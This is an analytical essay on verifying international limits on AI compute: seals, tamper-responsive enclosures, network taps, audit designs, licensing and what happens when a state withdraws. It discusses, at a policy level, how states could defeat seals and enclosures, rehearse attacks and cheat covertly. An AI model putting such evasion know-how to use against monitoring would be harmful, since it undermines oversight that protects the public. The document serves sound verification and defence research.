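An inspector who seals a rack notes the seal's identity and any features that make it hard to copy, then checks them against that record on the next visit. Between visits, cameras record who approaches the rack. Nuclear inspectors already work this way on a large scale. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency recently approved a dual containment and surveillance system for a dry storage facility in Brazil, which combines two independent measures so that an intruder has to defeat both.

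Seals have performed badly in independent tests. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 seals it examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported the same result for 198 more seals. Expensive, high-tech seals were often no harder to defeat than cheap ones. Both studies found that small changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could help a great deal, but the 2002 study noted that users almost never made them.

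One weakness of ordinary seals is that they have to preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, favour "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from installation and erase it when somebody opens them, so the intruder cannot repair the damage without knowing the secret.

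The tests are over 20 years old, and they measured how well a seal works alone. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself cautioned that defeating one seal does not mean defeating the whole security programme. But an AI data centre is harder to seal than a nuclear store, because technicians need to open computer racks often, while spent fuel can stay in a closed container for years.

### How many units to inspect

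As with altered servers, inspectors can check a random sample of sealed units. Suppose a state has 10,000 sealed units and has secretly opened 1 percent of them. If inspectors check 300, the chance of including at least one opened unit is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95 percent

That is also the chance of catching the state, provided the inspectors always recognise tampering. If they recognise it only a fraction *r* of the time, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01 × *r*)^300.

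| Share of opened units that inspectors recognise | Chance of catching the state with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 90% | 93% | 330 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,500 |
| 10% | 26% | 3,000 |

The verifier can therefore tolerate a moderately unreliable inspector. However, the table's figures hold only if the inspector's misses are independent of one another. A state laboratory might develop a tampering technique that leaves no trace the inspectors know how to find. The recognition rate would then be close to zero for every unit, and checking all 10,000 would not help. Given the Los Alamos results, the verifier would do better to put several kinds of seal on each unit and have a laboratory examine some used seals than to keep enlarging the sample.

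Inspectors may also suspect tampering where there was none. If they wrongly suspected 1 percent of untouched units, a round of 300 checks would produce about three false reports, but only about three true ones if the state had opened 1 percent of its units. Someone would have to examine all six units closely before accusing the state.

Larger enclosures greatly reduce the number a cheater must open but barely change the number inspectors must sample. Suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 accelerators wants to free 2,048, the number DeepSeek used to train V3. If each sealed tray holds four accelerators, the owner must open 512 of 25,000 trays. If each sealed rack holds 72, the owner must open 29 of 1,389 racks. About 2 percent of the units are compromised in both cases, so inspectors need to check 146 trays or 136 racks for a 95 percent chance of including a compromised one.

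### Sensors that detect an opening

Many tamper-responsive enclosures contain a mesh, a long conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A monitor measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Cutting or displacing the conductor changes the reading and triggers the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and disturbances in the supply voltage. They also suggest that several sensors each be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one part.

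These sensors need a battery for when the main power is off. If the battery also fails, the system has to treat the enclosure as compromised, because somebody could have altered it while the sensors had no power.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery by deriving a secret key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small differences in capacitance between meshes, so no two are exactly alike. The device measures its mesh's capacitance at start-up, calculates the key from it, and uses the key to decrypt other keys or data. The secret key is not in memory while the power is off. Drilling through the wall changes the capacitance, so the device calculates the wrong key and the data remains unreadable.

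According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), the difficulty is making the key survive ordinary environmental changes but not an attack. Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may also take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues note that a PUF enclosure could combine the two approaches by also probing its own walls while the machine is running.

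Radio sensing is the sensing method best suited to machines already in service. Two antennas inside a metal case exchange signals, which reflect off everything in the case and produce a characteristic pattern. Opening the lid or inserting an object changes the pattern. The method doesn't require wrapping the machine in a delicate mesh, and a technician can open the case for repairs, close it and record a new reference pattern.

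In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues tested the method on a working Dell server for ten days. A robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 mm thick through holes in the lid, 40 mm deep, while the processors alternated between idling and full load. Before the test, the researchers recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30 percent of radio frequencies that varied most. With professional equipment, they detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, they detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

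All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the two antennas covered well, and covering the rest would require more antennas. The researchers also tested only one type of intrusion and did not invite anyone to try to defeat the system.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues added a panel of 64 adjustable reflectors inside a desktop computer. Changing the reflectors at random makes the radio pattern unpredictable, even to an attacker who has studied an identical machine. The panel could also make the system less sensitive to moving fans and let it use less radio spectrum. The original system used 7 GHz, parts of which regulators reserve for other purposes. With the full range, the 2025 system detected a thinner needle at all 250 test positions. With only 20 MHz and an unadjusted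 panel, it missed the needle at 77 percent of them. At the same frequency, with random panel settings, it missed between 36 and 70 percent, so a practical system would depend on finding good settings.

### Disabling a finished accelerator

Erasing keys is enough if the verifier only needs honest reports, but enforcing limits on future use requires a response that disables the accelerator. Some ways of disabling it require changes to the chip's design, so they won't work for chips already in use.

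| Response | Suitable for an existing accelerator? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys of a monitor inside the enclosure | Yes | The accelerator works but can no longer prove compliance |
| Encrypt firmware or settings the accelerator needs, and lose the key | Only if the owner has no other copy | The accelerator stops until somebody supplies a copy |
| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Yes, with fairly simple added circuits | Permanent damage |
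| Trigger thousands of antifuses, tiny one-way switches spread across the chip | No | Permanent damage |
| Ignite a heat-producing material on the chip | Possibly, but experimental | Permanent damage |

An added circuit can't erase the H100's permanent identity key, so the verifier would rely on a separate key in the enclosure's monitor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each unit send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it.

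Encrypting an accelerator's firmware would disable it while leaving the hardware intact, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a state could revive all its chips after obtaining the firmware only once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer. For installed Nvidia chips, the state may not need an employee's help, because owners already download firmware from Nvidia's support portal.

The remaining option is physical damage. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors a good option for retrofits because they require no change to the chip, but describe no tests on a current accelerator. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a speaker at the BSides Las Vegas security conference demonstrated the physical destruction of an older Nvidia GPU, but installing the method in a data centre would first require permits, trained staff and safe containment.

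### Where to draw the boundary

A small enclosure has less surface to protect and exposes fewer accelerators if somebody breaks it. A large one is easier to add to existing machines, because it does not have to fit closely around a particular chip. In Nvidia's NVL72, the choices look like this:

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Their maximum heat | What has to cross the boundary | Simplest repair |
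|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | Every connection to the rest of the machine | Replace the chip or its board |
| Board | 2 | 2.4 kW | NVLink, other network links, power | Replace the board |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | NVLink, other network links, power, coolant | Replace the tray |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | Optical and management cables, power, coolant | Rely on spares, or open under supervision |
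| Building | Thousands | Tens of megawatts or more | Outside networks, power, cooling, goods, people | Work inside under observation |

The server in the radio experiment measured 45 by 76 by 9 cm, so its surface area was about 0.9 square metres. A rack 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 deep and 2.2 high has a surface area of about 9.4 square metres. If the rack holds 72 accelerators and a tray the size of the server holds four, the rack has less surface to protect per accelerator, about 0.13 square metres compared with 0.23 for the tray. But a single undetected hole in the rack's enclosure gives access to all 72 accelerators.

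Cooling is hardest at the chip. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Otherwise the enclosure has to contain the cooler too, and in air-cooled machines it needs openings for the air. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering these openings with a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, and monitoring the foam's exact shape with a radio sensor. In liquid-cooled machines, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary.

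Cabling is a reason to enclose the whole rack rather than individual trays. If the enclosure surrounds only a tray, the NVLink cables are outside it, and the owner could interfere with any traffic that the accelerators do not encrypt. An enclosure around the rack contains the NVLink cables and switches, although the optical cables to other racks and the connections for power and the management network must still pass through it.

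Petrie and Aarne describe a whole data centre as an extreme form of secure enclosure. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a similar arrangement technically sufficient to prevent violations at declared sites. In their version, inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras and other devices monitor the work. If doubts remain about some machines, the operator switches them off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. The last resort is to cut power to the whole building from a single point. This needs no change to any accelerator, but it needs the owner's continued consent, because the owner can turn the power back on.

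For machines already in use, tamper-evident enclosures look most practical around the rack or the building. A self-destruct system would be better fitted to individual trays, since one mistake would destroy four accelerators instead of the 72 in a rack.

### Repairs

Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure after sealing it, which is possible only if hardware seldom fails. The 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,000 H100s, suggest that it fails often. If hardware caused 78 percent of them, there were about 363 faults. (This is slightly too high, because the percentage covers only unplanned stops.) At the same rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have:

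363 ÷ (16,000 × 54) × 365 × 72 ≈ 11 faults per year

Many faults do not need a technician inside the rack. A restart clears some, and others occur in cables or switches outside it. Newer machines may be more or less reliable than Meta's H100s. If a quarter of the faults required replacing an accelerator, each rack would need about 2.8 replacements a year.

An owner could leave failed accelerators in place and keep the rack closed. After three years, about 8 of the 72 accelerators would have failed. To be 95 percent sure of having enough working accelerators, the owner would need to count 12 as spares and plan on only 60. If every fault were permanent, about 27 would have failed instead. Spares work better in NVL72 than in Google's TPU systems. NVL72 connects its accelerators through central switches, so the rest can continue when one fails. In the TPU systems, chips pass data through their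 neighbours, so one failure disrupts the network's routes.

The alternative is to open the racks under supervision. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, replacing each failed one immediately would mean about 3,800 openings a year, or ten a day. The yearly total is more than the number of field verifications the IAEA made worldwide in 2024, although watching a technician replace a part is a much smaller job. Servicing each rack once a year would cut this to about four openings a day, but on average 2 percent of the accelerators would be out of action, waiting to be replaced.

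Each time a rack was opened, an inspector would record the parts removed and added, then reseal it. The inspector would also have to take the failed accelerators away or destroy them. Otherwise, within a year, a dishonest owner could collect about 3,800 supposedly broken accelerators, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

Sealed trays make repairs easier, because a technician can swap in a tray that inspectors have already sealed and repair the faulty one later in a supervised workshop. With either arrangement, the agreement would need resident inspectors at the largest sites. Petrie and Aarne list the true maintenance rate, and how far operators could reduce it, among the main uncertainties in their design.

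### Certified modules and prototypes for AI servers

Manufacturers have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect hardware security modules, the small computers that hold cryptographic keys. The American standard FIPS 140 sets four security levels for these modules. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. IBM's 4767, an expansion card certified at level 4, has a mesh on all sides and sensors for voltage and temperature.

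In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with level 4 certification, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they used a software flaw and left the enclosure intact. These devices have a much better record than seals. However, the devices' makers publish little about their defences, and an intelligence service that had defeated one would have no reason to announce it.

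A security module has to destroy its keys before an intruder can read them, which takes very little energy. Disabling a large accelerator is harder, and FIPS certification does not test for it. The IBM card is also far smaller than an AI server and easier to cool.

Private Machines has made some progress towards protecting larger equipment. HashiCorp, whose software works with the company's ENFORCER SRX1, lists it as the first cloud server with level 4 certification. According to the seller's description in that listing, outsiders cannot reach the server's data even with physical access. A certified server is still useful evidence that a responsive enclosure can be larger than a card, although an AI tray would give off several kilowatts of heat.

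A start-up called TamperSec is working on enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometres. The company was still recruiting engineers to design and prototype the hardware, so this claim is better read as a goal than a result. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published an independent test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI server running at full power.

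### False alarms and sabotage

A self-destruct system needs extremely reliable sensors because a false alarm would destroy several of the owner's accelerators, whereas a false alarm from a seal only takes up some of an inspector's time.

The radio experiment is far from showing that. Staat and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that no normal reading would exceed it, which guaranteed zero false alarms in their results. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 false alarms a day, or 7,500 a day at a site with 25,000 trays.

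If the owner accepted losing one tray in a thousand each year, the site would lose 25 trays, or 100 accelerators, a year. Replacing them would cost $3 million at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s. Engineers could establish that the system was this reliable by running 1,000 trays for three years without a false alarm. The trial would also have to include ordinary conditions that the ten-day test left out, such as transport, vibration and changes in humidity.

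A shared cause is more dangerous than scattered faults because an earthquake, a cooling failure or a power cut long enough to drain the batteries could set off thousands of enclosures at once. Designers could start with a milder response, such as erasing keys and stopping the accelerator, and damage the chip only if several sensors detected tampering, but each extra check gives an intruder more time.

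The owner would also fear that a saboteur could destroy the machine by setting off the tamper response. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the processor that checks the work, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Somebody in the room could still do so. Staat and colleagues say an attacker would gain nothing by jamming their radio, because that would set off the response. This is true of a thief who wants the secrets inside, but not of a saboteur, whose aim is to set it off. The metal case gives some protection from outside signals, but guards would have to prevent other sabotage.

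A government might also suspect that its rival had built a hidden trigger into the enclosures. The two sides could check for one as they would with network taps, by agreeing on an open design and dismantling samples. A government that runs military work on the same machines might still accept only seals and refuse anything that could destroy the machines.

### How well the enclosures hold against a state

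An enclosure can't undo earlier tampering, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of machines before sealing them. A state that wanted to cheat covertly would then face seals, cameras and random inspections. Published research gives little reason to trust the seals alone, but the combination is more convincing, especially if the owner would have to open hundreds of units to cheat.

Seals deter tampering only while inspectors have access. Attacks on nuclear installations in Iran in June 2025 led to a complete suspension of inspections there, the IAEA's director general (2025) said that September. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). During such a gap, nobody can check whether the seals are intact, and two months would be long enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run.

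Tamper response does not depend on inspectors and can still matter after a state withdraws, though the state can then attack the enclosures openly. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current ones. They cannot say how much effort each device would take, which determines how quickly the accelerators return to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs a week for each enclosure and a state has 20 teams. Freeing 2,048 accelerators would take ten days if they were in sealed racks and six months if they were in sealed trays. If half the attempts destroyed the contents, both times would double and the state would lose about as many accelerators as it freed, a loss that a site with 100,000 could tolerate.

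The actual time per enclosure could be hours or months. Public research does not settle which, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better able to find out.

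## Combining retrofits, and what survives if the state withdraws

A verifier cannot rely on any single retrofit against a state that controls the building, but retrofits can cover one another's weaknesses. An owner who wants to forge an attestation report may have to open the server, which a seal or camera can reveal. Limits on cabling leave fewer links to tap. Network taps miss a training run that stays inside one copper-linked rack, but its power draw may reveal it.

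Suppose three checks each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5 percent

Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the owner has found a weakness that defeats all three. The combined chance falls to 70 percent, and any number of further checks with the same weakness could never raise it above 80. Several retrofits do share weaknesses of this kind:

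| Shared dependency | Retrofits that fail with it |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's keys | Licensing firmware, location reports, attestation |
| Control of doors and cabling | Taps, power sensors, link limits, seals |
| Trusted computers that repeat the owner's work | Taps, and power readings used to add up computation |
| A reliable way to tell what declared code is for | Attestation, taps |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it was allowed, that the declared machines did nothing else, and that the owner has no undeclared machines. They judge a whole scheme by the task the verifier does worst, because a cheating owner will exploit it. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden sites, the owner will build a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of detection, even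 if every rack has a second seal.

### A complete design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a whole system for existing data centres. It is a working draft in which Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes, and nobody has built the system yet. Cankaya assumes that the owner and the verifier are rival states, and that each may be working with all of its own companies.

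The design divides the accelerators into pods of a few hundred and puts a network tap on the link that carries each pod's prompts, answers and files. A pod of that size can run a large model without the model's internal traffic crossing the tap. The verifier also installs sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. These sensors can transmit only an alarm. The owner's data centre also contains an isolated auditing room with three small computer clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The room could be as small as three racks.

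Audits work much as they do in Cankaya's earlier note on taps. The verifier holds only hashes, the owner keeps the data or the means to reproduce it, and auditors repeat a random sample of the work. The owner also writes a manifest that matches hashes to jobs. The verifier does not need to trust the manifest, because each of the three clusters separately reassembles the files, repeats the computation and checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list. The clusters then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

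Repeating the work takes fast accelerators, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya therefore connects them to a small, simple computer that sends them the inputs but not the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised accelerator cannot fake a match to that answer.

Auditors can also recheck old records with better software. An owner who disguises forbidden work must therefore evade both today's tests and any that the verifier develops while the records are in storage.

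### When an audit finds a mismatch

If the owner cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, the owner fails the audit. If a repeated computation gives a different answer, the parties investigate, because the owner may have lied or the equipment may be faulty. They also investigate if the three clusters disagree, and no verdict leaves the room in the meantime. A corrupted cluster could disagree on purpose to leak secret information, since each blocked verdict can convey one bit. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on how many such disagreements they will tolerate.

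Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, ask for some machines to be paused temporarily, and finally impose partial penalties.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Unresolved disputes go to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, even if the technical evidence were excellent.

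### What the design assumes about physical access

Cankaya's system depends heavily on guards and cameras. They continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters, and which devices each person touches. Inspectors check random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals. Neither side relies on a foreign-made chip, even after inspecting it.

The paper does not specify how to install the equipment securely in a rival's building, and it lists the power supply among the open questions. It also assumes that a pod can communicate only through its tapped link. A state with its own technicians would try to violate that assumption and could secretly rehearse the attack on a copy of the system.

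Cankaya's reply is that a state trying to cheat secretly has to succeed every time. Drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the paper states the condition for deterrence as:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the expected gain to deter cheating. Sanctions might be a large enough penalty if the gain were a slightly better commercial model, but a government that expected a decisive military lead might accept the risk.

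Training is harder to cover than inference because pods training one model together must exchange gradients over fast internal networks, which the basic taps do not cover. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around a whole training cluster or tapping its internal networks, which is much more expensive. The version that could be ready soonest therefore suits sites that declare only inference.

An optional step is to fill a pod's memory with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden model, and then test that the data is still there. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. That is too slow for Clymer's proposal to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes if the site is to do any useful work.

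### Six layers and a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues' scheme is broader and less detailed. It has six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, any one layer could perform all four verification tasks if fully developed. Cankaya's system is close to a detailed version of the network-tap layer, with guards added, but it has no method for finding undeclared machines.

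The six layers are not entirely independent. For example, chips that refuse forbidden work would restrain a hidden cluster, but Baker and colleagues concede that someone may first have to find older clusters by other means.

The layers that rely on people can expose attacks on the technical layers. To defeat attestation across a data centre, a state needs people to find a flaw and tamper with the machines, and any of them might reveal the attack. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. But a covert project could use a much smaller group of carefully vetted staff, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know about a violation.

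*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes instead that the audits run in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. In one scheme, confidential computing on the chips produces the hashes, and in the other, network devices do. Both schemes send encrypted data to the centre, where computers run the checks without showing the data to either side. Running both schemes at once would give the verifier two sets of records that do not depend on the same keys.

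One shared centre is easier to guard than an auditing room at every site, but a single leak there could expose several countries' secrets. A shared centre also requires data to leave the owner's building, which Cankaya wants to avoid even when it is encrypted.

Harack and colleagues note that where such hardware is located affects how states view the possibility of leaving the agreement. A state that quit could seize an auditing room on its own territory, along with the verifier's equipment and test software. If the audits took place abroad, the departing state would have to leave its encrypted data in others' possession.

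### The installation in numbers

Consider a state with a million accelerators at ten sites, a total close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Chinese owners. A rough list of what the verifier would need looks like this:

| Item | Number | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | 3,900, plus spares | One for each pod of 256 accelerators |
| Power sensors, detailed version | 1 million | One for each accelerator |
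| Power sensors, coarse version | 14,000 | One for each rack of 72 |
| Auditing rooms | 10, with 30 racks in all | One for each site |
| Guards | 200 | Four posts per site, with five people to staff each post around the clock |

Baker and colleagues present the choice between one sensor per accelerator and one per rack as a trade-off between effort and precision. Suppose that fitting a sensor to an accelerator takes ten minutes and that 20 teams work eight hours a day. Fitting a million sensors would take about 1,040 working days, or four years. Fitting one per rack, at half an hour each, would take 43 working days. Installing the taps, at four hours each, would take 98. These durations are guesses, but even if they were far off, fitting one sensor per rack would still be much faster than fitting one per accelerator.

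Ten sites is probably too few for a country like China, and each extra site needs its own guards and auditing room. The draft treaty would let its technical body order a country to move its chips to fewer sites if inspectors could not cover all the existing ones.

Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $12 million for a pod of 256 accelerators, 1 percent is $120,000 per pod, or about $470 million for all one million accelerators. Edge taps should fit easily within that budget. Security work on every building might exceed it, since Cankaya says existing shielded rooms and power filters are unsuitable for installing at this scale.

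### What could come first

Some measures need almost no new equipment. In a staged version of the draft treaty, governments would declare and consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. Inspectors there could count machines, unplug cables between pods, seal racks, and have the owner switch off anything they could not check. Interviews and whistleblower channels could also start early.

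Staging gives a cheating state more time to hide its smaller clusters. The main text of the treaty therefore sets a single 120-day deadline for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and requires an updated register every 90 days after that. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which would prevent owners from stockpiling accelerators they claim have failed.

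Over the following months, the parties could add power meters on the main feeds, licensing firmware on chips with the right security features, and the first edge taps. Cankaya aims to deploy the whole system in weeks or months, and Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might need as little as several months of focused work. Both estimates look optimistic for equipment that nobody has built. For instance, the most advanced device for stripping hidden messages from network traffic is a reprogrammed commercial switch. Cankaya wants a simpler fixed circuit, not yet built, that would be harder to corrupt.

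Self-disabling enclosures and taps on the networks between accelerators would come later, because both need further development or large-scale manufacture. The draft treaty allows two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a state cheating in secret, then one to two years to retrofit it to chips that inspectors already track. Inspectors might therefore have to stay at the sites for three to seven years before remote checks could replace them.

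### The day after withdrawal

Everything so far assumes the state still wants to appear compliant. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons. A state that left an AI agreement would start from a stronger position than North Korea did, because it would already own the accelerators.

DeepSeek's V3 training run took about 2.75 million GPU-hours. If the work divided perfectly among 100,000 accelerators of the same speed, a repeat would take:

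2.75 million ÷ 100,000 = 27.5 hours

The run could finish before the draft treaty's 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint. A run 100 times larger would take about 115 days, which would give other governments some time to respond. How much a retrofit helps after withdrawal depends on how much time it adds to these runs.

| Retrofit | If the owner refuses it | Against covert cheating | The day after open withdrawal |
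|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware | Chips run without limits; inspectors can find the old firmware | Works until the owner finds a flaw or obtains a key | Chips run until their licences expire, perhaps 18 days |
| Location reports | Inspectors must visit to find the chips | Reveal chips that leave the country or stop replying | Reports stop |
| Attestation | The verifier has no signed records | Forces the owner to attack hardware or find a flaw | New records stop; old ones remain |
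| Link limits | Fast links remain, and inspectors can see them | Slow large runs unless the owner hides a link or spreads out the work | Last until the state rewires the site |
| Network taps | The verifier cannot check declared work this way | Catch false declarations by random sampling; miss traffic that bypasses them | Records stop, and the state can refuse further audits |
| Power sensors | The verifier loses an independent check on activity | Can reveal large runs; small ones fit within the margin of error | Readings stop |
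| Seals and cameras | Inspectors can see that they are missing | Expose some tampering if inspectors return | Provide no further evidence |
| Self-disabling enclosures | Accelerators remain open to tampering | Make each attack risk destroying the chips | Hold until the state defeats them |
| Switching machines off | Machines keep running, which power use reveals | Easy to check at declared sites | The state switches them on again |

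If a state withdrew with an average of nine days left on its 18-day licences, 100,000 accelerators could still supply 21.6 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly eight runs the size of V3. A state that withdrew just after renewing all its licences would get twice as much. The licence limit might not last even that long on Huawei chips in China, since Huawei signs their firmware.

Link limits would vary just as widely in how quickly a state could undo them. A state could return switches under its control to full speed within minutes. Recabling 780 pods would take about 20 days if 20 teams each finished two a day, but the state could start training on the first pods while the teams worked on the rest.

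Hashes collected before withdrawal would also lose most of their value, because the owner holds the data behind them and no longer has to produce it. Other governments would still have the register, which would show where the chips had been no more than 90 days earlier. That would help them decide where to direct sanctions, sabotage or a military strike.

### Whether the hardware should enforce the agreement

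Licences and self-disabling enclosures are the only retrofits that restrain a state after it withdraws its consent. A licence could also restrain machines that disappear from a declared site, if the owner had already installed the firmware. Supporters want these retrofits because they give others more time to intervene. The draft treaty's notes acknowledge the concern that existing chips make "breakout" too quick, meaning an attempt to build a forbidden system before others can intervene. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout to a decade or more, but would also end the chips' permitted uses. Four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

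The objection is that the same hardware gives others a means of coercion. Whoever controls the licences could stop a country's AI services during a dispute about trade or territory. Baker and colleagues warn of such adversarial use and advise caution with any verification tool that also enforces. Even if nobody ever cut off a country's services, fear of it might lead a government to refuse to join an agreement. If that government were the United States or China, the agreement would lack one of the two countries where most frontier development takes place.

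One reply is to require several parties to approve any enforcement. With licences, the arithmetic is simple. If *k* of *n* key holders must sign each renewal, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it by refusing:

| Signatures needed to renew | Holders who can block a renewal together |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 |

When five parties hold keys for signing licences, the number of signatures required determines who has control. If one is enough, a state with a key can renew its own licences forever, and if all five are required, any rival with a key can shut down that state's accelerators by refusing to sign. Requiring three of the five avoids both problems, but the outcome then depends on the holders that belong to neither side, and the two rivals would have to agree on who those holders are. Multi-party approval therefore protects a state much better against one hostile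 government than against a coalition.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give each bloc a strong motive to make them hard to open. For checking licences, they suggest two processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match, because a hidden flaw in a single processor could let its builder restrict the other bloc's chips. This duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

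Requiring the two processors' outputs to match protects against a back door in either one that secretly grants permission. But Aarne and Petrie would have the device lock if the outputs differ, so a bloc that could make its own processor give wrong answers could still shut down the other's machines.

Baker and colleagues' milder form of licensing lets the verifier watch approvals but not refuse them. It avoids that danger but places no restraint on a state that withdraws.

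### Switching off what nobody can verify

The draft treaty would deal with installed chips immediately by gathering them at monitored sites and giving inspectors continuous access. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Machines that nobody can verify would stay off. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined, they found this kind of consolidation only in the draft treaty, but they base their own analysis on consolidation.

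Power-off is easy to check. A disconnected rack draws no current, so inspectors do not have to infer from a power reading what the chips are calculating. Keeping chips off also gives owners a reason to accept other retrofits. If 256 accelerators can earn around $100,000 a day, keeping 100,000 of them idle costs about $39 million a day. An owner losing that much might let inspectors install taps fairly quickly.

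A state that withdraws could turn its machines back on within hours, so the restraint comes from how other governments would respond. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military action against AI hardware. It favours consolidating chips partly because they are easier to disable when concentrated. Other governments could therefore still coerce the state, but these measures are slower and more public than withholding a licence, and using them risks war.

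A government might also object that an enemy could use a register of sites as a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty. For two nuclear powers, consolidation with power-off is probably easier to accept than a rival's switch inside every machine, though it would do less to slow a state that had decided to withdraw.

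No retrofit covers chips that their owner never declares. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden machines to fail before the other parts of an agreement do, because violations will become possible at smaller and smaller sites. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.
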